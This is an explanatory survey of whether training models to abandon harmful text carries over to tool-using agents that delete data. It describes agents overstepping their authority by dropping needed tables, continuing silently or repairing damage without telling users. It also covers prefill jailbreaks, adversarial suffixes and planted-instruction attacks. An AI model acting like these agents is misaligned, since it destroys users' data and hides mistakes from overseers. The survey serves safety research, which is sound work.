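# Whether token-level safety recovery transfers to destructive actions by tool-using agents

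## What are token-level recovery and destructive tool calls?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. Companies use these models to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which can also operate software to run commands, edit files or change a database for a user. Both can go wrong partway through a response or task. For example, a chatbot might begin to explain how to break into a house, or an agent tidying a server might delete records the business still needs.

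Token-level recovery is when a model breaks off harmful text it has already begun and continues safely within the same answer. Researchers have found ways to train models to do this, but it is much less clear whether the same training helps with tool-using agents. Nothing is lost when a model abandons an unfinished answer, but a table deleted by an agent stays deleted until someone restores it.

### Tokens, refusal and prefill

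Models read and write in tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a token as a small unit of text "such as a word or piece of a word". The model produces one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and that token joins the input for the next position. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

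P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier words, so a harmful beginning makes a harmful continuation more likely. The formula also provides no way to revise earlier text. As Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated".

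Before releasing a model, developers give it safety training, which uses example answers and human ratings to make it decline harmful requests. Here, a refusal means declining before doing any of what the user asked. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. These openings can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had none, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

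Forcing the opening in this way is called a prefill. Someone else writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model must continue from them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to the company's older models, gives a harmless example in which a developer asks for a favourite colour and supplies the answer up to "it would be green because", leaving the model to give the reason. An attacker can instead supply the first words of a harmful answer, filling the place where a refusal would usually go. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of such answers, the rate at which safety-trained models produced harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

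Recovery could still help at that point. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user requests a manifesto urging workers to violence. The model starts to comply ("Sure,"), then emits a special reset marker and asks what the user wants, put in non-violent terms. The software discards everything up to the marker, so the user sees only the second attempt. Qi and colleagues use no marker, and their training examples go straight from a harmful beginning to a refusal. Both methods train the model on recovery examples, which start with harmful text and end with a safe continuation.

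### The agent loop

A model on its own can only write text. In an agent, a second program called the harness carries out what the model writes. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

1. The user gives an instruction, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a tool and its inputs, such as a shell command to run.
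3. The harness runs the call, sometimes after asking the user to approve it, and adds the tool result to the record.
4. The model reads the record and writes the next step. The loop ends when it answers without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how an agent handles a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Larger jobs can take dozens of calls. The instructions, the model's own messages, its tool calls and the tool results accumulate in one transcript, which the model reads before each step.

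In the formula above, x is the transcript. A model generates a tool call as a string of tokens, just as it generates any other text, which is the main reason to think that training on text might carry over to agents. The difference is that the harness executes the tool call in step 3. OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have side effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse".

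A destructive call is a tool call that deletes, overwrites or corrupts data the user did not agree to lose. The user's agreement is essential to the definition because the command itself is often routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, notes that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide commands that wipe files or discard unsaved work. The definition includes overwriting because it is at least as common as deletion. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, excluding any in which the user had asked for the destruction. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a working attack, 44% concerned unwanted writes and 39% deletions. The rest were leaks of secrets.

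### An agent frees some disk space

Suppose the owner of an online shop has a database server with a nearly full disk and tells an agent to free up space. The agent will finish in twelve steps, and these are the first six.

| Step | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check disk usage | 95% full |
| 2 | List the largest folders | The database takes up most of the disk |
| 3 | List database tables by size | `orders_2025` is the largest; its description is "used by refunds" |
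| 4 | Delete temporary files | 6 GB freed |
| 5 | Look for recent changes to `orders_2025` | No new rows since January |
| 6 | `DROP TABLE orders_2025` | Table dropped |

The command at step 6 removes the table and every row in it. This was a production table, which the live business used to look up last year's orders when a customer wanted a refund. The owner wanted to free up space but never agreed to lose those records. The agent next plans to drop `payments_2025` (step 7), delete old database backups (step 8), compress logs and clear caches (steps 9 and 10), check the disk (step 11) and report to the owner (step 12).

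The result at step 6 is an ordinary success message with no warning in it. A model can recognise the mistake at step 7 only by connecting that message with the description it read at step 3. The transcript contains all the evidence needed to make that connection.

The example is invented, but researchers have run a very similar test. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) told agents that a test database's disk was at 95% and asked them to reduce whatever took up the most space. Some agents dropped the backup copy of the orders table. The result makes the mistake realistic, but it doesn't show how often the strongest agents would make it, because the test used small models that anyone can download, most of them with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

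A tester can study step 7 without waiting for an agent to make a mistake. OpenAI lets developers send a conversation containing "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company no longer lets developers prefill the start of the final assistant message for Claude 4.6 and later models, but it still accepts inserted assistant messages earlier in the conversation. A tester can therefore still give the newest Claude models a history in which they appear to have just dropped a table.

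### Continue, stop, flag, repair

At step 7 the model can do four things.

- Continue: it drops `payments_2025`, as planned.
- Stop: it takes no further step of the harmful course. It drops no more tables and leaves the backups alone.
- Flag: it tells the owner, unasked, that it has deleted `orders_2025` and that refunds depended on it.
- Repair: it acts to restore what it damaged, for instance by copying the table back from last night's backup.

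Zhong and colleagues found that the agent continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where a report recorded its reaction. Most of their reports are complaints on software developers' issue pages, so the figure covers mistakes bad enough for someone to write up, and the rate across all agent mistakes may well be lower.

The other three responses can occur separately. An agent might stop dropping tables, clear the caches and report that the disk has plenty of room, leaving the owner to learn of the loss when the first refund fails. It might also flag the mistake without stopping, since a model can write a message and a tool call in the same turn. The owner would then read about the loss of `orders_2025` while the agent drops `payments_2025`. An agent can also repair damage without flagging it. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide malicious instructions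 in tool descriptions, reports that some agents, mainly ones running on DeepSeek and Claude models, carried out the poisoned call, noticed from the result that a file was gone, and started restoring it without involving the user. This is somewhat encouraging, but an owner who never hears of the episode cannot check whether the restored file is complete.

Attempting a repair can also do harm. If the agent restores the whole database from last night's backup, it brings back `orders_2025` but erases today's orders. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines a related problem, in which an agent's code fails after some of its changes have taken effect and the agent rewrites the code and continues. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, the attempt did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of those 30 duplicated something, and the others deleted user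 data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. These agents were trying to finish a job rather than undo damage, so the numbers do not apply directly to step 7, but they are a reason to count attempted repairs separately from stops.

The word "recovery" causes some confusion in this literature because papers use it differently. Trofimov and Novikov use it for resuming interrupted work. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which tests agents on 50 scenarios, uses it for repair, meaning getting from a harmful system state back to a safe one. In token-level recovery, a model instead changes direction in its own text. The nearest equivalents for an agent are stopping and flagging the problem.

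### Three moments and two situations

An agent could change direction while it is still writing a tool call. Suppose the model has written `DROP TABLE` but not the table's name. The harness runs only finished calls, so no data has been deleted yet, and stopping here is the closest parallel to abandoning a harmful sentence partway through. The harness can also block a finished call before running it, in which case Anthropic's software gives the model a rejection message instead of a result.

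Once the call has run, the agent is at step 7. The model can no longer prevent that loss by changing what it writes, but it can still prevent later ones. For example, it can still save the backups, which the current plan would delete in the next step.

A third opportunity comes many steps later, perhaps at step 12, when the model writes its report. By then, many unrelated calls and results have followed the call that dropped the table. In a long session, the model may no longer see that call at all, because Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary when the transcript approaches the limit of what the model can read. If the summary records only that the agent removed old tables to free space, it omits the description "used by refunds", which was the evidence that something went wrong.

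The user's intent also matters. A dismissed employee might tell an agent to destroy the shop's order records out of spite. The transcript could contain the same `DROP TABLE` at step 6, but the instruction was harmful from the start, and the agent should have refused at step 1. In the disk-space example, the task was harmless and the agent overreached. OpenAI similarly distinguishes harmful instructions from misunderstood tasks, such as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. An agent that obeys malicious text planted by a third party is closer to the overreaching agent, since its user asked for nothing harmful.

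The recovery examples described above come from the first situation, in which a user requests something harmful, the answer begins to provide it, and the model learns to stop. A model could learn two different habits from these examples. The general one is to check what it has just done and stop if it was harmful. The narrower one is to write a refusal whenever the text so far looks like a harmful answer to a harmful request. Either habit would fit the training examples and defeat a prefill. Only the general habit would apply at step 7 of the disk-space example, where the request was reasonable and the words `DROP TABLE orders_2025` could appear in any database manual.

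The question, then, is whether training on harmful text changes what happens at step 7. To answer it directly, a researcher would take two copies of a model and train them identically, except that one copy also receives recovery examples made of text alone. Both would then read the same transcript up to the result of step 6. Writing T for that transcript, transfer is the difference

P(stop or flag at step 7 | T, with recovery examples) − P(stop or flag at step 7 | T, without them).

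If the difference is positive, the researcher would also have to run both copies on a matching transcript in which step 6 deleted only temporary files that the owner was happy to lose. A model that halts there too has become more hesitant about deleting things in general, rather than learned to recognise a mistake. No published study appears to have made this comparison, so any answer for now must rest on indirect evidence.

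## How are models trained to abandon harmful text, and how well does it work?

Work on token-level recovery began in 2024, when Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. They gave safety-trained chat models from Meta and Google, and the base versions of those models, the same 330 harmful instructions, each followed by a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they measured how much the two versions' probabilities for the next token differed. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, a chat model would continue it much as its base version would.

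A model can look safe even if training changes only the first token of its harmful answers. Suppose training lowers the probability of that token to 0 but leaves the probability of the remaining tokens, given the first, at 1. The whole harmful answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model never produces it in ordinary tests. But if an attacker prefills the first token, the model produces the rest with certainty.

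Qi and colleagues trace the problem to what models are trained on. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that begins with bomb instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for answers it writes itself, leaves a similar gap because a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, and so is rarely penalized for what it would write there.

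Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason, which concerns the refusals themselves. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. If the model already gives the correct next token a probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. A base model that has just read "I cannot" can already complete the refusal, so it learns mainly from the first few tokens.

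They prove a version of this in which the base model gives every next token past some position a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions there (how strongly they respond to a small change in the model's parameters) is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes, and the researchers count a probability of around 0.5 as high. Still, in two Llama base models, probabilities rose sharply after the first tokens of an answer and then levelled off, as expected. This happened with both harmful answers and refusals, so a model tends to finish whichever one it has started.

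### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues responded by writing the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r, in that order. In one example, the first step of a bomb recipe is followed by "I cannot fulfill your request", with no transition.

They assembled 256 of these triplets. The refusals came from Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful answers from a copy of the same model whose safety training they had undone. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further, to minimise

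α · average of −log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ) + (1 − α) · average of −log P(y′ | x′)

- The first average runs over the triplets. It is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after k tokens of harmful text. The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as something already given, so this term never rewards the model for writing them.
- The second average runs over harmless instructions x′ from a public collection called Alpaca. The answers y′ are the ones the model gave before this training, so the term holds its ordinary behaviour in place.
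- The weight α is 0.2, which gives the triplets a fifth of the total.
- The length k is 0 half of the time, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a whole number from 1 to 100, with every value equally likely.

So only about one in ten training examples begins with harmful text. The researchers tested the trained model on instructions that did not overlap with the training set, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful.

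| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two attacks influence the model's answer indirectly. The first adds a computed string, usually gibberish, to the end of the user's instruction to make an agreeable opening more likely. The other tries many settings for how randomly the software picks tokens and keeps the most harmful answer. Training on recovery examples helped against both, although the added string still worked almost one time in five. The training made the model only slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions from 51.8% to 49.5%.

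A small amount of data produced these large effects. But the prefills in the table closely resemble the training examples, since both consist of a harmful request and up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

### The reset token

Zhang and colleagues published a related method three months later. They suspected that a model can judge a partly written answer more easily than it can foresee every request that might lead to harm. They therefore trained the model in two stages to emit the reset marker described earlier, a single special token.

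The training data is built from a set of prompts x, each with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. Software cuts the unsafe answer at random points until a separate model, called a safety classifier, labels the opening as unsafe, so that the opening contains enough harm to recognise.

In the first stage, supervised training, the model imitates examples by minimising

−log P(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x)

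The first term of the loss trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then give the safe answer. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. As in Qi and colleagues' work, the loss excludes the unsafe opening, because making that opening more likely would make the model less safe.

The second stage is preference training, which uses two kinds of answer pairs and raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

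- For resetting: the better answer is the unsafe opening, a reset and then the safe answer. The worse one is the unsafe answer in full.
- Against needless resetting: the better answer is the safe answer in full. The worse one is the opening of the safe answer, a reset and then the unsafe answer.

In the first kind, both answers begin with the same unsafe words, so the probability of those words cancels out and the model learns only from what comes next. In the second kind, the worse answer contains a needless reset and also ends badly, so a model could learn to avoid the bad ending without learning that the reset was needless.

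After a reset, the user never sees the deleted text, but the model goes on reading it, because it remains in the model's input.

Zhang and colleagues trained base versions of two models, and for each they also trained a comparison model on the same data without resets. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 1,033 harmful prompts, first with the prompts alone and then with the start of a compliant response prefilled.

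| Training | Unsafe answers | Resets | Unsafe answers after prefill | Resets after prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no resets | 5.3% | – | 85.6% | – |
| Supervised, with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 25.2% | 66.7% |
| Supervised and preference, no resets | 5.2% | – | 85.0% | – |
| Supervised and preference, with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 2.6% | 98.9% |

With both training stages, resets cut unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5%, and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Supervised training alone achieved little on ordinary harmful prompts. The model reset in 0.2% of cases and gave an unsafe final answer in 4.8%, so it finished nearly all the unsafe answers it began. Yet the same model reset two thirds of the time when someone else had written the unsafe opening. A model can evidently learn to abandon a planted opening while still finishing its own unsafe answers, which is a reason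 for caution about any agent test that relies on inserted messages.

After preference training, the model had the opposite problem. It reset on half of the harmful prompts, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty. Some of these resets were false alarms. In one case, the model had already refused to write a guide to fake news, then reset and refused again. But the models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety. This may be because the harmful request triggers the reset at least as much as the text the model has written since. That would be the narrower of the two habits described earlier, and it would not help at step 7 of the disk-space example.

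The safety data consisted of 1,367 pairs of chat answers, mixed with 12,260 pairs on general topics. In early trials, an even split had made the models noticeably less helpful but not much safer.

### Fixing one passage

Restarting makes sense when the whole request deserves a refusal, but it discards good work when a model has written pages of correct code and then a single offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to fix only the offending passage. The model emits a token that names the kind of violation, copies out the harmful words, emits a second token, writes a replacement and then continues its answer. Each kind of violation has its own token, so an operator can turn off correction for that kind alone. A medical researcher, for example, might not want a model that keeps correcting its medical advice.

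BSAFE trains models on 128,000 questions and answers written by a larger model. Each question is "not obviously harmful", and each answer starts well but later includes harmful sentences. The test similarly uses 100 helpful answers that turn toxic, each cut off partway into the toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases without special training, 45% with a resetting method and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison favors BSAFE because the test resembles its training data. It also suggests that learning to restart after harmful openings does little to stop a model from continuing an answer that turns harmful in the middle.

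In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found that training on the BSAFE data made a model worse at general chat. It won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary chat model. The new version starts from good answers written by the model itself and inserts a harmful passage into each, so the correct continuation is already known. It also shortens the correction to two tokens, one naming the violation and one giving the number of tokens to delete. As with the reset token, software deletes the text, but the model can still read it.

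The model first undergoes supervised training on 300,000 of these examples, then reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a second model, the critic, checks them for harmful passages. The reward depends on what the critic finds.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without going back | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and does not go back | −1 |
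| Deletes text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |

The effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, depended on the test. When attackers planted harmful text in the middle of an answer, ordinary chat models continued it 68% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Supervised training alone cut this to 3–6%, and reinforcement learning left it about the same, at 3–7%. On plain harmful requests, where any mistake is the model's own, the failure rate was 14–17% after supervised training and 1–2% after reinforcement learning. Consistent with the reset results, imitation was enough to deal with planted text, but models handled their own mistakes much better after practicing on them.

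Some of that improvement came from the trained models making fewer mistakes in the first place. When the researchers blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its failure rate rose from 1% to 18%, still below the ordinary chat model's 24%.

The model also earns the same +1 reward for deleting a harmful passage and continuing well as for never writing the passage. This is reasonable when the user never sees the deleted words, but an agent that drops a database table can't restore it by deleting the command it wrote.

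### Longer stretches of harmful text

Qi and colleagues trained models on harmful openings of at most 100 tokens and tested them on openings of at most 40. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer openings. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected its answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, and prefilled other models' responses with openings of various lengths from those answers. A model passed if it refused within the next 50 tokens.

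Training on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues helped less as the prefill grew, and the refusal rate was about 40% after 500 tokens. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang, Estornell and colleagues regard as strongly trained for such recovery, fell below 25% after 100 tokens. More training at greater depths would presumably help models withstand longer prefills, but the researchers expect attackers to respond by making prefills longer still.

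Their own method does not change the model's parameters. In the chat format, a few fixed tokens called the assistant header mark the start of the model's turn. Models learn to refuse directly after this header, so the method inserts it again in the middle of an answer. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the answer there. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues.

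With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. At that depth, Gemma 2 9B refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the set of harmful requests. With recovery examples instead, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, and with neither it almost never refused. A second version skips the extra writing and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the header, which brought refusals close to 100%. Apparently the models could still recognise the text as harmful while continuing it, and a new turn let them act on that. An agent gets a new turn after every tool result, so this finding is mildly hopeful for step 7. However, the check depends on the model recognising harm in the transcript, and in these tests both the request and the answer were openly harmful.

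The same researchers found that recovery can be lost quickly. They took a Gemma 2 9B model trained on recovery examples and trained it for 50 steps on harmless instructions, and its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had reported that their recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original model when trained on harmless data, but recovery from long prefills seems easier to lose. Training a model on tool use after recovery could therefore erase some of its ability to recover.

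Lyu and colleagues instead want models to practise recovery at any position in an answer, including after a long, proper refusal. Their method inserts short harmful passages at random places in a refusal, picks the insertion that the current model is most likely to follow, and trains the model to resume refusing from there.

### Recovery inside a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can go wrong too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made stronger models continue from the first 200 words of a weak model's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model then answered only 35% of harmful prompts safely, down from 72%.

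In training, half of the relevant prompts are prefilled with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning, which contains a plan to comply with a harmful prompt or to refuse a harmless one that merely sounds dangerous. The model continues from there. Its reward depends only on its final answer, and it learns only from the tokens it wrote itself. The training rules out the simplest narrow habit, always refusing after a prefill, because a model that did so would fail on the harmless prompts.

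This study also has the best control. Peng and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with the same reinforcement learning method, but without the flawed reasoning. This is close to the two-copy comparison proposed at the end of the previous section, but it uses text instead of an agent's transcript. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were as follows.

| Test | Original model | Without flawed reasoning | With flawed reasoning |
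|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same prompts, with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Helpfulness score on harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The benefit extended to some attacks unlike anything in training. One disguises a harmful request as a code-completion task, in three formats. The copy trained without flawed reasoning answered safely in 52% to 63% of cases, and the copy trained with it did so in 79% to 85%. Of the results covered so far, this is the one where recovery training carried over to the input least like its training data. But the underlying request is still harmful, and the output is still text that nothing executes.

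Prefilling flawed reasoning during training helps if only some of the harmful prompts get a prefill. When every harmful prompt had one, the model became less safe than when an intermediate share did, because it was never trained to start its reasoning well.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against using reasoning from other models, because a fixed collection covers few of the ways a model can fail and the model's own failures change during training. In their method, a monitoring model reads the reasoning as it is generated and marks the first unsafe token. The software cuts the reasoning there, stores the fragment and later has the model continue from it, rewarding the model for ending safely. New fragments replace the oldest ones when the store is full. The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 prompts and report the largest gains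 against unfamiliar attacks.

Peng and colleagues did find that the source of the flawed reasoning made little difference, since passages from a Llama model trained a Qwen model about as well as passages from the Qwen family. Both results can hold, because Peng's concerns which outside model supplies the text, while the other concerns whether the text comes from outside at all. The objection is stronger for agents, because a transcript of shell commands and database results differs much more from any of this training material than one model's reasoning differs from another's.

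Even so, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that every major family of open-weight models was still vulnerable to prefills.

### What the training data contain

| Source | Safety data | Where the harm starts |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | In the request |
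| Zhang, Chi and colleagues | 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe chat answers | Usually in the request |
| Sel, Li and colleagues | 128,000 questions whose answers contain harmful sentences and corrections | In the answer |
| Sel, Keshava and colleagues | 300,000 good answers with a harmful passage inserted | In the answer |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse | In the request |
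| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts | In the request |

The general material mixed in with these data consists of chat, instructions and mathematics. No paper in the table describes tool calls or tool results in its training data. The models were also fairly small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues mention tool-using agents only as future work, for which they propose inserting the assistant header just before an action runs. That could prevent a destructive call, but it would come too late for one already in the transcript.

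The last column of the table matters almost as much as the missing tool calls. When the request itself is harmful, a model can recover by judging the request again and ignoring what it has written since. That strategy gives the agent no reason to stop at step 7, because the owner's request was harmless. The two data sets from Sel and colleagues are closer to the agent's situation, because in them a reasonable request leads to an answer that goes wrong partway through.

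Even in those two, the harm is visible in the words, because an insult is recognisable on its own, unlike the command at step 6. Zhang, Chi and colleagues write that unsafe text is often easy to spot afterwards, but that a model may find it harder to notice other errors, such as faulty reasoning or invented facts. Dropping the wrong table during a legitimate job looks more like one of these other errors.

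The examples also give models little practice in telling users about harmful output. In the reset and deletion methods, software removes the harmful passage and the user reads a clean answer. In the data from Qi and colleagues, the harmful text is followed by the refusal the model would have given to the instruction alone, so the refusal doesn't mention that text. A model could learn all of this and still have no practice in telling a user that it has just deleted something they needed.

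## What changes when the harm is an action that has already run?

The methods in the previous section all act on an unfinished answer. At step 7 of the disk-space example, the deletion is already complete, so some parts of text recovery may no longer make sense.

### When the harm happens

A harmful answer does its damage as someone reads it. If a model stops 20 tokens into a 400-token guide to breaking into a house, the reader never gets the other 380 tokens. A delete command might be only ten tokens long, and it does all of its damage when the harness runs it.

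Recovery inside a half-written call could therefore prevent the harm, and the model often has more than ten tokens in which to recover. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the developer's application runs a tool after the model's response has ended. *SchemaFill* (2026), a paper on generating tool calls faster, describes a setup in which the model can write several calls in a row and the software runs none until the sequence is complete. In that setup, an agent that wrote steps 6 and 7 together could still back out of the first `DROP TABLE` while writing the second.

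A system can also check a tool call after the model writes it but before the call runs. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), when a separate safety filter flags a proposed call, the model either refuses in plain text or proposes a safer call, which the filter checks again.

*Conveyor* (2024) proposes saving time by running a script while the model is still writing it, rather than waiting for the finished call. In its example, the first 12 lines of a 13-line program run this way, so a deletion near the top would be complete before the model finished writing.

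The format of a tool call can also hinder recovery. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting in which the model can only produce tokens that fit the tool's declared input format, so it can't break off halfway through a call to address the user. It could write a refusal inside the command, but that may not help. If it has written `rm -rf backups` and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request", the shell still deletes the backups folder, because it treats the extra words as the names of more files to delete. To recover, the model has to complete the call as something harmless, which is a different skill from switching to a refusal.

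### Discarding the record

When a model trained by Zhang, Chi and colleagues resets, software discards the harmful opening, and the user waits about a second longer for a clean answer. Discarding the text is enough because the harm was in the text itself.

If an agent did the same at step 7, the software would hide the `DROP TABLE` call and its result from the owner, and the agent would carry on from step 5. The table would still be gone, and the owner would have lost the only sign that it needs restoring. Applied literally, this kind of recovery therefore works against flagging, even though the model can still read the discarded text that records the deletion.

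*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made to the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can undo only some of the changes.

Existing products can already rewind a conversation without undoing the actions the agent took during it. The rewind menu in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files that it changed or deleted with shell commands. If shell commands made the only changes since the chosen point, the menu offers to rewind the conversation but not the files. A user who rewinds the conversation probably knows what happened, but the model no longer has any record of it.

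Something similar could happen after an interrupted answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers cases where a classifier cuts off a response. Developers must remove or rephrase the turn that caused the problem, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. The sample code empties the message list. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but reusing the code in an agent would erase the agent's record of every call it had made.

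*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint before every action an agent takes. When a reviewing model decides that an attempt has gone wrong, the software restores the environment to a checkpoint and removes the abandoned steps from the agent's history, but keeps a note of what the agent learned from them. The note leaves out claims about the environment's current state, since restoring it may have made them false.

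They tested this on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent did best with both parts of the method, completing 76.75% of tasks, compared with 67.89% with neither. Keeping only the notes helped about as much as only restoring the environment, with completion rates of 70.48% and 69.37%. However, the completion rate measures whether the agent finishes its job, and the notes are written for the agent. An owner whose table is missing also needs a note explaining the mistake.

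### What the model needs to know

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that safety methods designed for text cannot work for actions, because the harm lies somewhere else. Disinformation, they write, is equally harmful whoever asked for it. Its harm is a function of the output alone, h(output), and a model can learn such a function from labelled examples. An action a exercises some authority, auth(a), such as the power to delete an account, and the user has granted some authority A. The action goes too far when

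auth(a) ⊄ A

meaning that it uses authority the user did not grant. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from text that someone else planted. Neither fact appears in the output.

Li and Zhao give the example of the call `delete_user(7731)`, which looks harmless as a piece of text. An agent retrieves a document containing a request to demonstrate account deletion "as part of QA testing", though no user has authorised this. They report that a model trained to resist planted instructions obeyed 78% of such requests because the wording contained none of the cues that the training had linked to danger. The original model refused, they report. They conclude that training cannot make actions safe, and that software outside the model must check each call against the permissions the user has granted.

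Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf data/old` on a developer's laptop, where the folder contains scratch files that the developer has said are disposable. Another agent runs the same command on a production server, where the folder contains customers' invoices. Any rule that reads only the command must give the same verdict on both, so if the two cases are equally common, the rule will be right half the time.

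The contrast with text is less sharp than Li and Zhao suggest, since a security team can use a convincing phishing email for training and a fraudster can use the same email to deceive people. Li and Zhao also show that the limits of the user's permission are missing from the model's output, but then treat them as missing from its input too. Users often state these limits in the transcript, for instance by announcing a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. *AIRGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking calls before they run, lists the legitimate sources of authority as the user's task, system or organisational policy, and explicit consent, all of which can appear in a transcript.

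The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, and these fall into two overlapping groups. In 38, the model ignored the instruction, and one agent explained that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". Better training might fix this kind of failure, since the information was available and the model didn't use it. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when software compressed a long session. These reports fit Li and Zhao's account well, because a model can't obey a rule it no longer sees.

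Recognising a mistake also takes less information than authorising an action. *AIRGuard* distinguishes data, which can inform an agent's decisions, from authority, which alone can permit a side effect. The description "used by refunds" could not have given the agent permission to drop `orders_2025`, but it is good evidence that dropping the table was wrong. To recognise its mistake at step 7, the agent doesn't need to know everything the owner would allow.

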